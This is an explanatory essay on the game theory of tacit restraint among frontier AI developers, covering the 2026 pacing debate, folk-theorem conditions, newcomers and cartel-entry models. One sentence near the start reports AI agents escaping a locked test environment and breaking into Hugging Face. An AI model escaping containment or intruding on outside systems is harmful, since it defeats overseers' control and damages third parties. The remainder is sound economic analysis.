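# New entrants and short-lived players in tacit restraint among frontier AI developers

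## Tacit restraint and why it needs patience

A frontier AI developer is a company, or in principle a state, that trains some of the most capable AI models. Under tacit restraint, these developers each hold back because they expect the others to do the same, with no enforceable agreement among them. The prospect that rivals will return to full speed deters each developer from breaking away. Economists know the pattern from industries in which a few firms keep prices high without a contract, and game theorists have worked out in some detail when it can last.

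Whether tacit restraint can last depends on which developers are involved. New ones keep arriving, including startups, projects that give their models away, and governments that decide late that they want their own frontier model. Some of these newcomers may care little about what rivals will do to them in a few years, so restraint among the leading developers may not survive their arrival. The problem became practical in 2026, when the leaders began to talk openly about slowing down.

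### The pacing debate of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A week later, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, soon afterwards gave the number of signatures as 1,324.

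*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the people he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option of one. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem in terms of game theory: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat.

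For a few weeks in August, the leading labs seemed to slow down. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, its newest model, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described the pause as perhaps the first public case of a lab slowing a model over cyber concerns. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow behind a safety car and nobody overtakes. He conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. Slowing together without a formal agreement is very nearly tacit restraint, but the episode is weak evidence of it, because an outside observer cannot tell whether a lab is holding back because its rivals are or because it is alarmed by its own models.

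Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. Every frontier lab would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, which would require a waiver from US antitrust law. The last step would be coordination with China, at four levels ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, and that any slowing depended on others.

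The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, while sceptics suspected the leaders of seeking rules that would protect them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

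By early December the talk had produced one declared delay, some access for evaluators and many proposals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) excerpts the second part of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called that a substantial delay in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He also asked for a federal law. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

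Developers kept releasing products throughout this period. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi recorded new frontier models from OpenAI and Google in November. Anthropic released two of its own on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Little of this is tacit restraint in the strict sense. Anthropic's delay and the promises about evaluators are explicit pledges. Developers can withdraw their pledges, and in February 2026 Anthropic had softened an earlier promise to pause. The law that Amodei wants would be an enforceable agreement or close to one, because a regulator could block a training run. Tacit restraint requires no promises and has no outside enforcer, so each developer relies on its guess about the others. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, was closer to this, since it applied only if every rival did the same. The November delay had no such condition, and Amodei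 explained it by Anthropic's own safety and security standards. Pledges can still support tacit restraint, because rivals can learn from them what pace to expect and what would count as abandoning the restraint.

### A game between two incumbents

Whether a developer's guesses about the others are enough to hold it back depends on its incentives, as an example with two incumbents, A and B, shows. Incumbents are leading developers that are already part of the restraint. In each period, each chooses either to restrain (develop at the slower pace) or to push (go as fast as possible). The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

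| | B restrains | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A pushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this single round, which the players will repeat, the stage game. If A and B play it only once, both push. Pushing gives A 5 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B pushes, so it is A's static best reply whatever B does. A static best reply is the choice with the highest payoff in the current period, given what the others are doing. B faces the same payoffs, so each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios referred to.

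Repetition helps because B can answer tomorrow what A does today. How much that worries A depends on its discount factor, written δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Suppose that both developers follow a grim trigger: each restrains until someone pushes, and from then on pushes forever. It is convenient to express every stream of payoffs as an average per period, which means multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − δ. If A restrains forever, its average is 3. If A pushes, it collects 5 once and 1 in every later period, an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ. A therefore holds back if

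3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

The right-hand side equals 5 − 4δ, so the condition holds when δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, breaking away yields an average of 1.4 per period, so A has no reason to do it. At δ = 0.4, it yields 3.4, and the restraint fails at once.

No threat can sustain steady mutual restraint if δ is below 1/2. A can always secure 1 per period by pushing, so B cannot punish A more harshly than the grim trigger already does. Milder threats require more patience. If B races for just two periods and then returns to restraint, A needs a δ of about 0.62.

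The threshold equals the gain from breaking away (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for pushing alone and racing together (5 − 1). If the payoff for pushing alone were 9, the threshold would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. Amodei's remark about labs a few months apart suggests that the temptation to break away may well be large, because one sprint can change who leads when labs are that close.

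Fear of disaster can make restraint easier or harder to sustain. If a developer is frightened enough of losing control of its own system, pushing alone may be worth less to it than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, and then it restrains as long as it trusts the other to do so. The New Indian Express summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute on a two-player AI race, in which this case is called Trust. But if racing together is so dangerous that it pays less than the 0 from falling behind, B would rather fall behind than race A, and its threat to resume the race is no longer believable. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin show in a paper that remains the standard reference that, in repeated games generally, punishing a deviator must be in the punishers' own interest.

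### What the folk theorem requires

The calculation for A and B is one instance of the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the payoff the others could hold it to. In the example, that payoff is 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the result holds for any two players who discount the future, with threats that are credible at every stage. For three or more players, they added a condition that lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment. The grim trigger in the example, in which everyone returns to the one-round outcome after a deviation, is a simpler version that dates back to James Friedman.

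The theorem shows only what can happen. Both developers pushing forever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Lopsided arrangements can be equilibria too if the players are patient. Suppose A pushes alone in every other period and both restrain in between. A then averages about 4 and B about 1.5, which is still better for B than an open race. The theorem doesn't single out the outcome with 3 each, and patient developers may race simply because each expects the other to.

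Patience is the most obvious of the theorem's conditions. δ reflects both a company's patience and the chance that future payoffs will arrive. If A values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's but sees an even chance that someone will have won the race for good by then, its effective δ is 0.45, and it pushes. Anyone who takes Trump's remark literally is in roughly that position.

A known final period makes tacit restraint harder still. Fudenberg and Maskin recall the classic result for a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end. Neither player fears punishment in the last round, so neither holds back. They then have nothing to lose by pushing ahead in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a long but finite game can support almost every outcome that an endless one can, if each player thinks there is even a small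 chance that the other has unusual motives and will, for example, hold back when doing so is against its interest. Whether AI development has a finish line is disputed, and much of the case for tacit restraint depends on the answer.

Players must also see each other's deviations. Suppose B needs k periods to discover that A has started to push. A then collects 5 for k periods instead of one and, by the same algebra, restraint requires δ^k ≥ 1/2. With a lag of two periods, A needs a δ of at least about 0.71, and with a lag of four, about 0.84.

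Such lags are a real difficulty in AI. The New Indian Express observed that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Anthropic's delay is a good test case. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody will see the day pretraining starts. It accepted that something had moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

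Several of the 2026 proposals would shorten the lag. The embedded evaluators could do so by publishing what they find, though thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were not granting the full access they had promised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argued for compulsory public reports on how far AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI has also suggested that labs publish how their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changes over time. None of these would show a rival's plans, but they might reveal a sprint before the finished product did.

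The remaining condition is that the same players meet in every period. The grim trigger deters A because A will still be there when B retaliates, and because A has been earning 3 a period that it stands to lose. A newcomer, meaning a developer or state that enters after the restraint has begun, has earned nothing from it so far. The longer the restraint has to last, the more newcomers it must survive. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

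A newcomer that expects to stay can in principle become one more patient player. The harder case is a newcomer that cares mainly about the current period, and so breaks the condition of patience as well. A startup may need a striking model before its money runs out, and its founders may plan to sell the company long before any renewed race could hurt them. An open-weight project publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and no later punishment can undo the release. A newly ambitious government may enter for security or prestige, under leaders who expect to leave office before other states respond.

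## What a player who ignores the future changes

In game theory, a long-run player is present in every period and cares about future payoffs, while a short-run player cares only about the current period's payoff. A short-run player may leave after one period, or stay but give later periods no weight. In the MIT lecture slides *Reputation*, Manea treats a series of one-period players and a single very impatient player as the same thing.

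Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, showed how the folk theorem changes when only some players are patient. They start from a prisoner's dilemma between one long-run player and a succession of opponents who each play once. In the running example, A stays and a different developer replaces B in every period. If the two choose simultaneously, each new developer pushes, because pushing gives it a higher payoff whatever A does and it will be gone before A can retaliate. A expects this and pushes too, so both get 1 in every period, however patient A is.

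The result changes if the visiting developer has to move first and A can answer within the same round. A answers a push with a push, so the visitor gets 3 for restraining and 1 for pushing, and it restrains. A could then get 5 by pushing, but later visitors would stop trusting it, so with the payoffs of the example A restrains too if δ is at least 1/2. If A has to move first, the visitor pushes regardless and restraint collapses again, because a short-run player responds only to what others do in its own period.

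### Which outcomes survive

The general result requires some notation. A mixed action assigns a probability to each of a player's available actions, such as 60% to restraining and 40% to pushing. A profile α lists one action, mixed or not, for each player. Player i's expected payoff from α is g_i(α), and α_−i lists the actions of everyone except i. B is the set of profiles in which every short-run player plays a static best reply to the others.

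In equilibrium, play must lie in B in every period, because the short-run players correctly anticipate what the others will do and choose the action with the highest current payoff, whatever is promised or threatened for the next period. This constraint changes both ingredients of the folk theorem: the payoffs that the long-run players can reach and the payoff to which the others can hold each of them.

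A player who ignores the future shrinks the set of reachable payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues define V as the set of long-run players' payoffs from all profiles in B, plus every average of those payoffs. Players can reach the averages by alternating between profiles or by letting a public lottery pick one. V excludes any outcome that requires a short-run player to act against its immediate interest, even if everyone would be better off with it.

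The harshest available punishment also becomes milder. The payoff to which the others can hold player i is its minmax value, which in this setting is

m_i = min over α in B of [ max over a_i of g_i(a_i, α_−i) ]

The other players choose the profile that leaves i worst off after i's best response, but they can choose only from B. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a long-run player 1 chooses a row and a short-run player 2 chooses a column. Player 1's payoff comes first.

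| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| Down | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

Player 2 could hurt player 1 most by choosing Right, which leaves player 1 with −2. But player 2 loses 1 by choosing Right and always gains 2 by choosing Left, so a short-run player 2 never chooses Right. The worst it will do to player 1 is choose Left, so player 1's minmax value is 0. It would be −2 if player 2 were a long-run player, who might accept a loss now to keep a threat credible. Similarly, if incumbent A broke the restraint, B could not count on a newcomer to help punish A unless the newcomer gained from it immediately.

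Player 2 chooses Left only if player 1 plays Down at least half the time, and then player 1 gets −1/2 or less, which is below its minmax value of 0. Player 1 therefore has to cooperate in its own punishment. It will do so if it is patient and the punishment is followed by a better payoff.

By the theorem, the long-run players' payoffs lie in V in any equilibrium, at any discount factor δ, and each of these players gets at least m_i. If everyone can observe the probabilities players used, then any point in V that gives each long-run player more than m_i is an equilibrium outcome once δ is close enough to 1, with threats that are credible at every stage. The proof also needs the original folk theorem's condition about rewarding those who punish.

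The lower bound is easy to prove. A long-run player knows what mixture of actions it will face in each period, so it can always choose the action with the highest payoff against that mixture, which by definition gives it at least m_i. For the converse, Fudenberg and colleagues construct strategies in three phases. The players follow the intended profile until one long-run player deviates. The others then hold the deviator to its minmax value for a fixed number of periods. After that, play settles on a profile that gives everyone a lower payoff than the original one, with a small bonus for each long-run player except the deviator so that they are willing to carry out the punishment. Deviations by short-run players go unpunished, because punishing someone who doesn't care about the future would lower the others' payoffs and deter nobody.

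### A newcomer that always pushes

The two three-player games below extend the theorem by Fudenberg and colleagues to incumbents and newcomers. Their paper is not about AI, and it does not contain these games or their payoffs.

Suppose that a newcomer, N, joins A and B and pushes in every period because pushing pays it most whatever they do. N's presence costs an incumbent x in a period in which that incumbent restrains, and y in a period in which it pushes. The cost might consist of lost customers, lost investors or a smaller lead. The incumbents' payoffs become:

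| | B restrains | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 − x, 3 − x | −x, 5 − y |
| A pushes | 5 − y, −x | 1 − y, 1 − y |

A and B can no longer reach any outcome in which all three restrain, but they may still be able to restrain between themselves. Under the grim trigger, A compares 3 − x in every period with 5 − y once and 1 − y ever after. It holds back if

3 − x ≥ (1 − δ)(5 − y) + δ(1 − y)

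which simplifies to

δ ≥ (2 + x − y)/4

If x = y, the threshold is still 1/2, as it was before N arrived, regardless of the size of the loss. Suppose a newcomer takes 2 from each incumbent whatever the incumbent does. Each incumbent then gets 1 if they restrain and −1 if they race. Restraint still beats racing by 2, and breaking away still gains 2 in the first period.

If x exceeds y by 1, the threshold rises to 3/4. If the gap reaches 2, A and B do no better by restraining together than by racing, and no amount of patience will keep them from pushing. N's arrival can also make restraint easier to sustain. If N lowers a pushing incumbent's payoff by 0.5 more than a restraining one's, perhaps because N's business depends on copying whatever the leaders have just built, the threshold falls to 3/8.

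A newcomer that nobody can deter undoes the incumbents' restraint only if it hurts incumbents that hold back more than it hurts those that push ahead. An incumbent that cites a fast-growing rival as its reason for speeding up therefore has to show that doing so would win back some of the business it is losing, not just that the rival is taking it.

The formula also shows how many newcomers restraint can withstand. With δ = 0.9, A and B can sustain restraint with a gap of up to 1.6. If each newcomer adds 0.3 to the gap, restraint can last through five newcomers but not a sixth. If there is a substantial chance that someone wins the race for good, so that the effective δ is 0.6, the second newcomer ends it. These counts assume that the harms from newcomers add up, which may be too pessimistic because newcomers also take business from one another.

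Patient incumbents could also tacitly agree to take turns, with A pushing in one period and B in the next, since V includes averages. Each would then average (5 − x − y)/2, which is more than the 3 − x from restraining together once the gap between x and y exceeds 1. With x = 1.5 and y = 0, for instance, turn-taking averages 1.75, compared with 1.5 for mutual restraint and 1 for racing. Turn-taking beats racing for any gap below 3, so sufficiently patient incumbents could keep up half of their restraint after full restraint had become impossible. Half might not be of much use, though, because one incumbent would be going at full speed at any given time.

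### A newcomer that enters only when both hold back

N pushed unconditionally in that game. Many newcomers will instead enter only if the incumbents' behavior leaves an opening. Suppose that in each period some potential newcomer decides whether to enter for that period. If it enters while both incumbents restrain, its model compares well with theirs and it earns 2. If it enters while either incumbent pushes, the frontier moves past its model and it loses 1. If it stays out, it earns 0. Its entry lowers a restraining incumbent's payoff by x and a pushing incumbent's by y, as before.

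The incumbents would most like to restrain together while the newcomer stays out, which gives them a payoff of 3 each, but they cannot sustain this at any discount factor. When both restrain, the newcomer gets 2 by entering and nothing by staying out, so the outcome is outside B. Threatening to race next year does not deter the newcomer, which will have taken its 2 and left by then. This holds even though entry is certain only when there is an opening. Entry that is merely possible raises further problems.

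A and B could let the newcomer in and restrain anyway, for 3 − x each, but this is harder to sustain than restraint with an always-pushing newcomer. If A breaks away and a race follows, newcomers stay out, so A ends up with 1 per period rather than 1 − y. The race is therefore a weaker threat. With x = y = 1, restraint needs a δ of at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 when the newcomer always pushes. With y = 1 and x = 2, no δ is high enough. In both games, the newcomer's effect on the threshold depends on how much it hurts the incumbents while they restrain compared with how much it would hurt them in the race that would follow. Here it would stay out of the race and not hurt them at all.

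The alternative is to keep the newcomer out by making the opening uncertain. Suppose that each incumbent independently restrains with probability q and pushes otherwise. Both restrain with probability q², so entering earns the newcomer

2q² − (1 − q²) = 3q² − 1

It stays out as long as q² is no more than 1/3, which means that q can be at most about 0.58. With the newcomer gone, an incumbent's average payoff is

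3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q²

This rises with q, so the incumbents do best at the limit of 0.58, where each gets about 2.40. That is less than the 3 they would like, but if x exceeds about 0.60, it is more than the 3 − x they would get by tolerating entry.

If A and B each decide by lot whether to go at full speed, the newcomer must not know the results when it decides whether to enter. Otherwise it would enter whenever both draws came out as restraint, so a public coin toss would not work. A and B must also be able to check each other's draws afterwards, because otherwise neither could tell whether the other had kept to the agreed odds. Fudenberg and colleagues call this observable mixing. An auditor might hold sealed draws, though no developer has proposed anything of the kind.

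A simpler way to exclude the newcomer is again for the incumbents to take turns pushing. One of them is then always at full speed, so the newcomer never gains by entering, and each incumbent averages about 2.5 if both are patient, slightly more than the lottery gives them. Taking turns requires less patience than mutual restraint. The incumbent whose turn it is to restrain gets 0 now and could get 1 by pushing as well, but giving up that 1 to get 5 in the next period is worth it at any δ of 1/4 or more. The incumbents do better still by combining the lottery with turn-taking. If one restrains for certain and the other restrains with probability 1/3, and they swap roles every period, the newcomer stays out and they average about 2.67. Tolerating entry is better than this only if x is below about 0.33.

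These arrangements all do little for safety. The newcomer stays out only if the chance that both incumbents restrain is at most 1/3 in every period, so at least one of them will be pushing at least two-thirds of the time. If the purpose of restraint is a slower frontier, keeping this kind of newcomer out defeats it. Letting the newcomer in would keep both leaders at the slower pace, though the benefit depends on how close to the frontier the newcomer can get. The invented payoffs leave out the risks that developers impose on everyone else, so the arrangement with the highest payoffs for A and B may not be the safest.

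### When rivals see only the action

Suppose nobody can check the draws. At q = 0.58, an incumbent earns about 3.31 in a period when it pushes and about 1.73 when it restrains, so each incumbent would like to push every time and blame the lottery. Rivals who see only what it did cannot tell whether it cheated or followed its draw.

In an ordinary repeated game, with long-run players only, this would hardly matter. Fudenberg and Maskin found that the folk theorem holds whether or not players can see one another's probabilities. The players need mixed actions only as punishments, which they never have to carry out if all goes well. Short-run players change this because it may take a mixture, period after period, to keep them doing what the long-run player wants. Fudenberg and colleagues show the consequence with this game, again between a long-run player 1 and a succession of short-run players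 2:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| Down | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

Player 1 wants player 2 to choose Left, which player 2 does only if the probability of Down is between 1/2 and 100/101. Player 2 prefers Middle if the probability is lower and Right if it is higher. Player 1 does best by playing Up and Down with equal probability, which gives it an average payoff of 3. If others can verify the probabilities, a sufficiently patient player 1 can get this payoff in equilibrium.

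If others see only the action, player 1 can never get more than 2. The reasoning runs as follows. Let v be the best payoff that any equilibrium gives player 1, and suppose that v is more than 2. Player 1 then has to get more than 2 in the first period of some equilibrium, so player 2 must be choosing Left with positive probability, and player 1 must be playing Down some of the time. Player 1 must therefore be content to play Down. But Down pays it at most 2 now and at most v later, so

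v ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δv

which means that v is at most 2 after all. The discount factor drops out. To keep player 1 from always playing Up, later play has to take back the extra 2 that it earns each time it does, and this brings its average down to what Down pays.

The general bound has the same form. Call the actions that a player uses with positive probability the support of its mixed action. Then player i's payoff cannot exceed

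v*_i = max over α in B of [ min over a_i in the support of α_i of g_i(a_i, α_−i) ]

In equilibrium, a long-run player earns at most v*_i. This is its payoff from the least profitable action in its own mixture, when it chooses the mixture that makes that payoff highest and the short-run players respond in their own immediate interest. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this ceiling applies at every discount factor δ below 1. For a game with a single long-run player, they also prove that every payoff between m_i and v*_i is an equilibrium outcome when δ is high enough.

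Some equilibria need no public lottery and have some intuitive appeal. The short-run players track the long-run player's payoff against a target. When it gets too far ahead, they switch to an outcome of the one-round game that is worse for it until its payoff is back on target. If the long-run player did not discount the future, these corrections would not reduce its long-run payoff, and a payoff of 3 would be possible again. With even slight discounting, the most it can get is still 2.

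In a version of the AI game with only one incumbent, one developer is far ahead of all the others. It earns 3 if it restrains and 2 if it pushes, because it has no close rival to beat and pushing is risky. A potential newcomer earns 2 by entering if the leader restrains and loses 1 if the leader pushes, so it stays out if the leader restrains no more than a third of the time. If the newcomer can verify the leader's odds of restraining, a patient leader can restrain a third of the time and average about 2.33. If it can't, the leader can average at most 2 with the newcomer out. It could get that by always pushing, so it gains nothing from partial restraint. It will either push or, if x is below 1, restrain and let the newcomer in. The leader could average more than 2 if newcomers thought there was some chance that it was the type that always keeps to its odds, but that takes a reputation.

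Two incumbents are in a better position than one. *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) extends the analysis to several long-run players who see only one another's actions. As δ approaches 1, the players can get arbitrarily close to any payoffs in V that give each of them at least m_i and at most v*_i. The ceiling v*_i applies to each player separately. In the game with the conditional newcomer, it is 5 for each incumbent, because an incumbent that pushes alone earns 5 without any mixing. The lottery's average of 2.40 is well below 5, so patient incumbents lose nothing when the draws are secret.

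Two players can compensate each other. If A pushes more often than expected, later play can shift in B's favour, for example by letting B push alone a little more often. The prospect of this loss discourages A from pushing too often, and B gains what A loses, so the pair as a whole is no worse off. A lone leader has no partner to gain what it loses in later play, so that value is wasted. Levine and Fudenberg, in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, give an investment example in which two competing capitalists, whose conduct others cannot fully see, may both end up worse off if their firms merge.

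All of this assumes that the others see the action itself, which in AI they often do not. Fudenberg and Levine show that noise lowers the payoff ceiling of a long-run player that has to randomize between actions. They return to the game with payoffs of 4 and 2 and suppose that each action is sometimes mistaken for the other. Player 1's ceiling then drops below 2, because it is sometimes punished for Up after playing Down. The ceiling is 1.75 if one action in ten is misread, and it returns to 2 as errors become rare.

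The two incumbents can also cope with noise if they are very patient and each one's conduct leaves separate evidence, however imprecise. The proof that they can hold each other to account relies on this separate evidence. If the only public evidence were the overall pace of AI progress, B could see that someone had sped up but not whether it was A or a newcomer, and the result would no longer guarantee that the two could enforce any restraint on each other.

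## How the prospect of entry weakens restraint, and what cartels show

The prospect of a newcomer can weaken restraint before the newcomer exists. If A expects a startup or a government to end the restraint soon, A has less to lose by breaking away now, and B can work this out too.

### A newcomer that has not arrived yet

Suppose that in the running game a newcomer arrives with probability q in each period, and that once it arrives, everyone races from then on. (In the lottery above, q was the chance of restraining. From here on it is the chance of entry.)

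It is easiest to count only what an incumbent earns above the race payoff of 1. Restraining earns A an extra 2 in every period that the restraint lasts. The restraint survives to the next period with probability 1 − q, and A discounts that period by δ, so the extra payoffs add up to

2 + 2δ(1 − q) + 2δ²(1 − q)² + … = 2 / (1 − δ(1 − q))

Pushing earns an extra 4 once and nothing afterwards. A therefore holds back if the sum is at least 4, which simplifies to

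δ(1 − q) ≥ 1/2

The chance of entry, q, has the same effect on restraint as impatience. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, restraint holds for any q up to about 0.44, but with a δ of 0.6 it holds only up to about 0.17. How much the newcomer will hurt the incumbents in the race doesn't matter, provided it is equally likely to enter whether or not A has pushed.

These figures depend heavily on how fast rivals can respond, and the threat of entry weakens restraint most when they respond slowly. Suppose a period is a year, with δ = 0.9. If B could notice a push and answer it within a quarter, δ per quarter would be about 0.97, and the incumbents could tolerate a quarterly q of about 0.49, which is about a 0.93 chance that a newcomer arrives within the year.

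Economists have derived the same condition for firms that keep prices high. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, consider two firms that an outside innovator may wipe out with probability ρ in each period. The firms can sustain the high price if δ(1 − ρ) is at least 1/2. They also analyse a visitor that enters for a single period with probability µ, sells at cost, and leaves. The incumbents earn nothing extra in that period but resume their collusion afterwards, and the condition becomes

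δ ≥ 1/(2 − µ)

At δ = 0.9 the incumbents can tolerate a chance µ of 0.89 that a short-lived newcomer enters, and at δ = 0.6 a chance of 0.33. For any δ, this is exactly twice the chance they can tolerate for an innovator that displaces them permanently. A short-lived newcomer is therefore less of a threat to restraint if the incumbents can resume it once the newcomer has gone.

### When restraint attracts the newcomer

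So far q has been fixed, but restraint is likely to raise it. High prices leave profits for an outsider to take, and a slower frontier leaves a gap between what the incumbents release and what the available chips and methods would allow. The three variations below extend the running game and do not come from the published models.

In the first case, newcomers arrive only while the incumbents restrain, and a race keeps them out for good. A newcomer that gets in stays, and lowers each incumbent's payoff from 1 to 0 in the race that follows. Restraint now risks a permanent loss that racing avoids, and at δ = 0.9 the highest tolerable q falls from 0.44 to about 0.13. The tolerable q peaks at about 0.17, when δ is a little below 0.8, and is only about 0.02 at δ = 0.99, because very patient incumbents give so much weight to the permanent loss that they would rather go on racing and keep newcomers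 out.

In the second variation q grows as the gap widens, say by 0.05 a year. At δ = 0.9 it passes the limit of 0.44 in the ninth year. But if A and B know in advance that entry will become almost certain, restraint fails from the start. Both would push in the last year in which holding back could still be worthwhile, and the backward reasoning about a known final round then rules out restraint in every earlier year. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 2005), distinguishes a game with a constant chance of ending, which looks the same however long it has lasted, from one that must end before some date, which behaves like a finite game even if nobody knows exactly when it will end. This distinction explains why a rising q can have a different effect from a constant one. Restraint can still survive if q rises but levels off below the limit.

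Incumbents can also choose weaker restraint. Suppose they slow down by a fraction s of the full amount, the benefit and the temptation shrink in the same proportion, and the chance of entry, q, is 0.8s. At δ = 0.9, full restraint fails because a q of 0.8 is far too high, but restraint survives with s up to 0.56. Weaker restraint does not reduce the total slowdown that the incumbents can expect before someone enters. At half strength, a newcomer takes twice as long to arrive on average, so the product of depth and duration stays the same. If newcomers need a gap of some minimum size before they can compete at all, a gentle slowdown achieves more than a drastic one. In this calculation, drastic restraint is better only if there is some reason to want the slowdown early, such as a safety problem that needs solving first.

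### One more firm to share with

A newcomer may also join the restraint instead of ending it. The standard analysis concerns n equal firms that sell the same product and compete on price. If all keep to the high price, they share the total profit π, so each earns π/n in every period. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes all of π once. A price war then reduces everyone's profit to zero. Each firm keeps to the high price if

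(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum discount factor (δ) at which firms can sustain the high price is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each newcomer leaves the others with a smaller share to protect and a larger share to gain by undercutting. Firms with δ = 0.9 can keep the price up with ten members but not with eleven. At δ = 0.6, two firms can sustain the high price but three cannot. If the two incumbents know that a third firm will enter next year, they both undercut now, because they know the high price will end after this year anyway.

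Newcomers also tend to start small, which gives them less reason to show restraint. By the same algebra, a firm with a share s of the collusive profit needs a δ of at least 1 − s. A newcomer with a tenth of the market must therefore be as patient as each member of a ten-firm cartel, even if it has only one rival. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares, since they usually reflect deeper differences in cost or quality. Cost differences also matter in themselves, because a low-cost firm has less to fear from a price war. Suppose customers will pay up to 60, one firm has a unit cost of 20 and the other of 10, and they split the market equally. The cheaper firm can still earn 10 a unit in a price war by selling just below its rival's cost, so the minimum δ it needs to keep colluding is 0.625, compared with 0.5 if costs were equal. An AI developer that reached the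 frontier cheaply by copying the leaders would likewise have less to fear from a price war.

The 1 − 1/n condition probably doesn't fully apply to AI developers. It assumes that the benefit of holding back is a fixed sum to divide and that a lone deviator takes all of it. But part of what AI developers gain from restraint is a lower risk of disaster, which they all enjoy without dividing it. If each developer gets 3 when all show restraint, a lone deviator gets 5, and racers get 1, the threshold for δ is 1/2 for any n. The number of developers then matters less than the δ of the least patient one, since a single deviation sets off the race. Actual developers are somewhere between these two cases, because they compete for the same customers and investors but also face the same dangers. In some models of AI racing, additional competitors raise the risk of disaster itself.

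### Models of collusion with free entry

Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion cannot last without barriers to entry, for two reasons. High prices attract entrants that end the collusion, including some that plan to take a quick profit and leave. Firms that expect entry also have less to fear from retaliation, because their profits will disappear anyway.

A few models reach a more favourable result for the incumbents. Chen and Obara (2023), in *Repeated Oligopoly with Entry*, trace this result to work that includes Joseph Harrington's 1989 paper on collusion when entry is almost free. A newcomer that expects a price war after it enters does not expect to recover even a small cost of entry, so it stays out and the incumbents keep the high price. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* explains that the incumbents then deter entry without spending anything and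 charge the monopoly price throughout, as long as all of them can coordinate on a very harsh response.

Friedman and Thisse (1994), in *Sustainable Collusion in Oligopoly with Free Entry*, study the opposite policy, in which the incumbents let the newcomer in. They show that firms can go on earning more than a normal profit without preventing entry, up to the number of firms that could survive if they never colluded. The incumbents accommodate each entrant gradually. Macleod, Norman and Thisse (1987), in *Competition, Tacit Collusion and Free Entry*, present an earlier model in which firms enter as if competition would follow, then choose a collusive price.

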